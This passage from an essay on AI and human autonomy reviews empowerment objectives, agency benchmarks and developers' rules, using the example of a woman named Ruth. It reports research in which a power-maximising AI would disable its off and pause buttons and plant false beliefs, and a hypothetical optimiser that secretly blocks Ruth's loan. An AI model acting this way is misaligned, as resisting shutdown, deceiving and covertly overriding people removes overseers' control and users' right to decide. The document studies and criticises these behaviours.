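When each action always has the same result, empowerment depends only on how many different states a person can reach. It therefore has the same problem as ranking sets of options by how many they contain, since eight brands of toothpaste count for as much as eight careers. Empowerment is also hard to calculate in realistic settings, so researchers often replace it with *effective* empowerment, which is based on the actions a person tends to take instead of the ones that would maximise empowerment. This can give strange results. If Ruth always takes the door to the harbour, her effective empowerment is 0 even though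 the other seven doors are open, because we already know which door she will take.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned this feature into a method for training coding assistants. When a programmer writes routine code, her next words are easy to predict, so they carry little information. The researchers trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the next step became uncertain, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to one trained more conventionally. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

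This seems a sensible way to divide up programming, but a choice that is easy to predict can still be important. Even if Ruth's friends all know that she will choose the harbour, she might still want to choose it herself.

Helping one person can also take power away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to increase one user's effective empowerment, with a bystander on the same grid. Depending on the set-up, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, in between 27 and 96 per cent of the grids they generated. The assistant gave no weight to whether the boxes were in somebody else's way. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the objective made a large difference on the same grids. Ruth's optimiser would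 also have had to take account of the other people on the rowing club's waiting list.

### Counting the goals people can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tries to avoid some of these problems by measuring how many goals a person can reliably reach. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that she would reach it if she tried. It squares these chances, adds up the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. If she is sure to reach whichever of eight goals she chooses, she again has 3 bits.

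Squaring the chances lowers the score when Ruth's choices don't reliably determine the outcome. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can choose only which of two coins to toss, and the tosses lead to four different outcomes, she can give each outcome at most a one-in-two chance. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has 0 bits. The original measure gives her 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which option she chose.

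The measure also allows for human error. In Heitzig and Potham's model, someone who would pick what she wanted about 60 per cent of the time from six options would do so only 16 per cent of the time from forty. The sum is then about 2.1 for six options and 1.0 for forty, so the AI would offer her six. This stops it from giving Ruth too many brands of toothpaste to choose from, although the measure still counts six brands as much as six careers.

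Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, conclude that such an AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and slightly prefers quick results. Her chance of getting what she wanted, reduced a little for any delay, is 89 per cent with no confirmation and 96 per cent if the AI asks once. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once. The AI would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because knowing this helps them plan. Being able to plan is one of the main benefits of Yudkowsky's stable rules, and here the AI has its own reason to provide it.

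When several people are involved, the AI gives extra weight to those with the least power. A person with *b* bits of power adds 2^(−*ξb*) to a total that the AI tries to keep small, where *ξ* sets how strongly it protects the weakest. Suppose *ξ* is 1, and Ruth and each of the five islanders have 1 bit. Steering Ruth into nursing takes away her bit, which adds ½ to the total. If steering her also gives each islander a second bit, that subtracts 5 × ¼ = 1¼, so the AI steers her. A *ξ* of 2.6 would protect her from five islanders however much they stood to gain, but for any fixed *ξ*, enough islanders could outweigh her. Anyone who thinks Ruth has a right to decide will object to this AI for the same reason as before, because it is still maximising something, in this case people's power.

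Heitzig and Potham also describe behaviour that is worrying in itself. The AI would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed the button, and by its measure they would lose power. It would usually leave a pause button working, but it might disable that too if it expected people to press it often or if its help was important enough. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them to reach their goals. It would withhold the means of self-harm unless it thought the person probably wouldn't use them that way, so it would presumably not give Ruth the drug that destroys her ability to think.

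They point out that the AI would do these things only when doing so increased human power by its own measure, and they aren't sure that all of them are undesirable. But deceiving people to widen their options seems at odds with leaving them in charge. Most of these conclusions come from small mathematical models or informal reasoning. In the one simulation they reported in 2025, a robot learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way, without being told where she wanted to go.

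### What current assistants do

In 2023 Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argued that an AI can do what people intend and still be unsafe, because it can change what they intend. They wanted designers to treat preserving people's long-term agency as a separate aim. Anyone who worries about adaptive preferences has the same reason to want this.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tried to measure whether AI assistants support people's agency. They had a language model write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six kinds of behaviour. They sent the messages to 25 assistants, and another model scored the replies by deducting points for specified faults:

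| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid value manipulation | Asks for help with a choice based on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim without asking about it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
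| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and on deferring important decisions (59.5 per cent), but lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1 per cent). Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7 per cent. All the assistants tested are now at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

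When 468 people scored some of the same replies, they often disagreed with each other. The scoring model agreed with their average better than individual people did. This is some evidence that it applied the criteria sensibly, but not that the criteria capture autonomy. Tom would like an assistant to choose his flat. If it gave the choice back to him, it would score well on deferring important decisions, and Wall might approve, but Tom could complain that it had ignored his decision to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers shouldn't treat the scores as a target.

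The tests also use single messages from invented people. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but more often when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some cases, the assistant wrote a whole personal message that the user seemed to send unchanged. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly, so an assistant trained to please people could learn to take over more of their decisions.

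Developers' published rules cover both autonomy and well-being. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistants to raise concerns about a user's plans where appropriate, but to inform people rather than influence them. These rules are closest to treating autonomy as a right to decide, with some weight for welfare. Anthropic's test for reliance differs because it depends on what a person would endorse, so it protects non-alienation more than sovereignty.

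### Ruth's boatyard

Suppose Ruth, now forty, plans to leave surveying and borrow money to buy a boatyard. The optimiser forecasts that the yard will fail within three years, and that if it told her this, she would thank it and go ahead anyway. But it could quietly get the bank to refuse the loan. Suppose also that Ruth will have 70 units of happiness and 10 of autonomy if she buys the yard, and 85 of happiness and 6 of autonomy if the bank refuses.

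If autonomy matters only as a means to welfare, and welfare is happiness, the optimiser should block the loan to gain the 15 units. It must first check that this figure accounts for the chance that its forecast is wrong, what Ruth would learn by failing, and the alarm other people would feel if they found out. Mill would expect at least one of these to change the decision, but a good enough optimiser could account for all three and still block the loan.

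If autonomy is part of welfare, Ruth also loses 4 units of autonomy when the optimiser blocks her loan. The optimiser should block it only if each of those units is worth less than 3.75 units of happiness. If each is worth 3, she loses the equivalent of 12 units of happiness and gains 15, so the optimiser should block the loan for her boatyard.

If each unit of autonomy also makes the outcome better by 1 apart from her welfare, the loss rises to 16 and the optimiser should let the loan go ahead. But suppose she would later lose 6 units of autonomy through bankruptcy, because she would have to take whatever work she could find. Buying the yard would then leave her with 4 units, fewer than if the bank had refused, and the optimiser should block the loan for the sake of her autonomy. Chappell would still defer to Ruth and let her buy the yard.

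If Ruth has a right to decide, the optimiser should show her the forecast, answer her questions, and let the bank treat her like any other customer. It could interfere only to prevent something much worse than a failed boatyard, or if she had asked it at thirty-five to stop her from ever borrowing to buy a boatyard. If she told it at forty that she had changed her mind, it would have to decide which request to follow.
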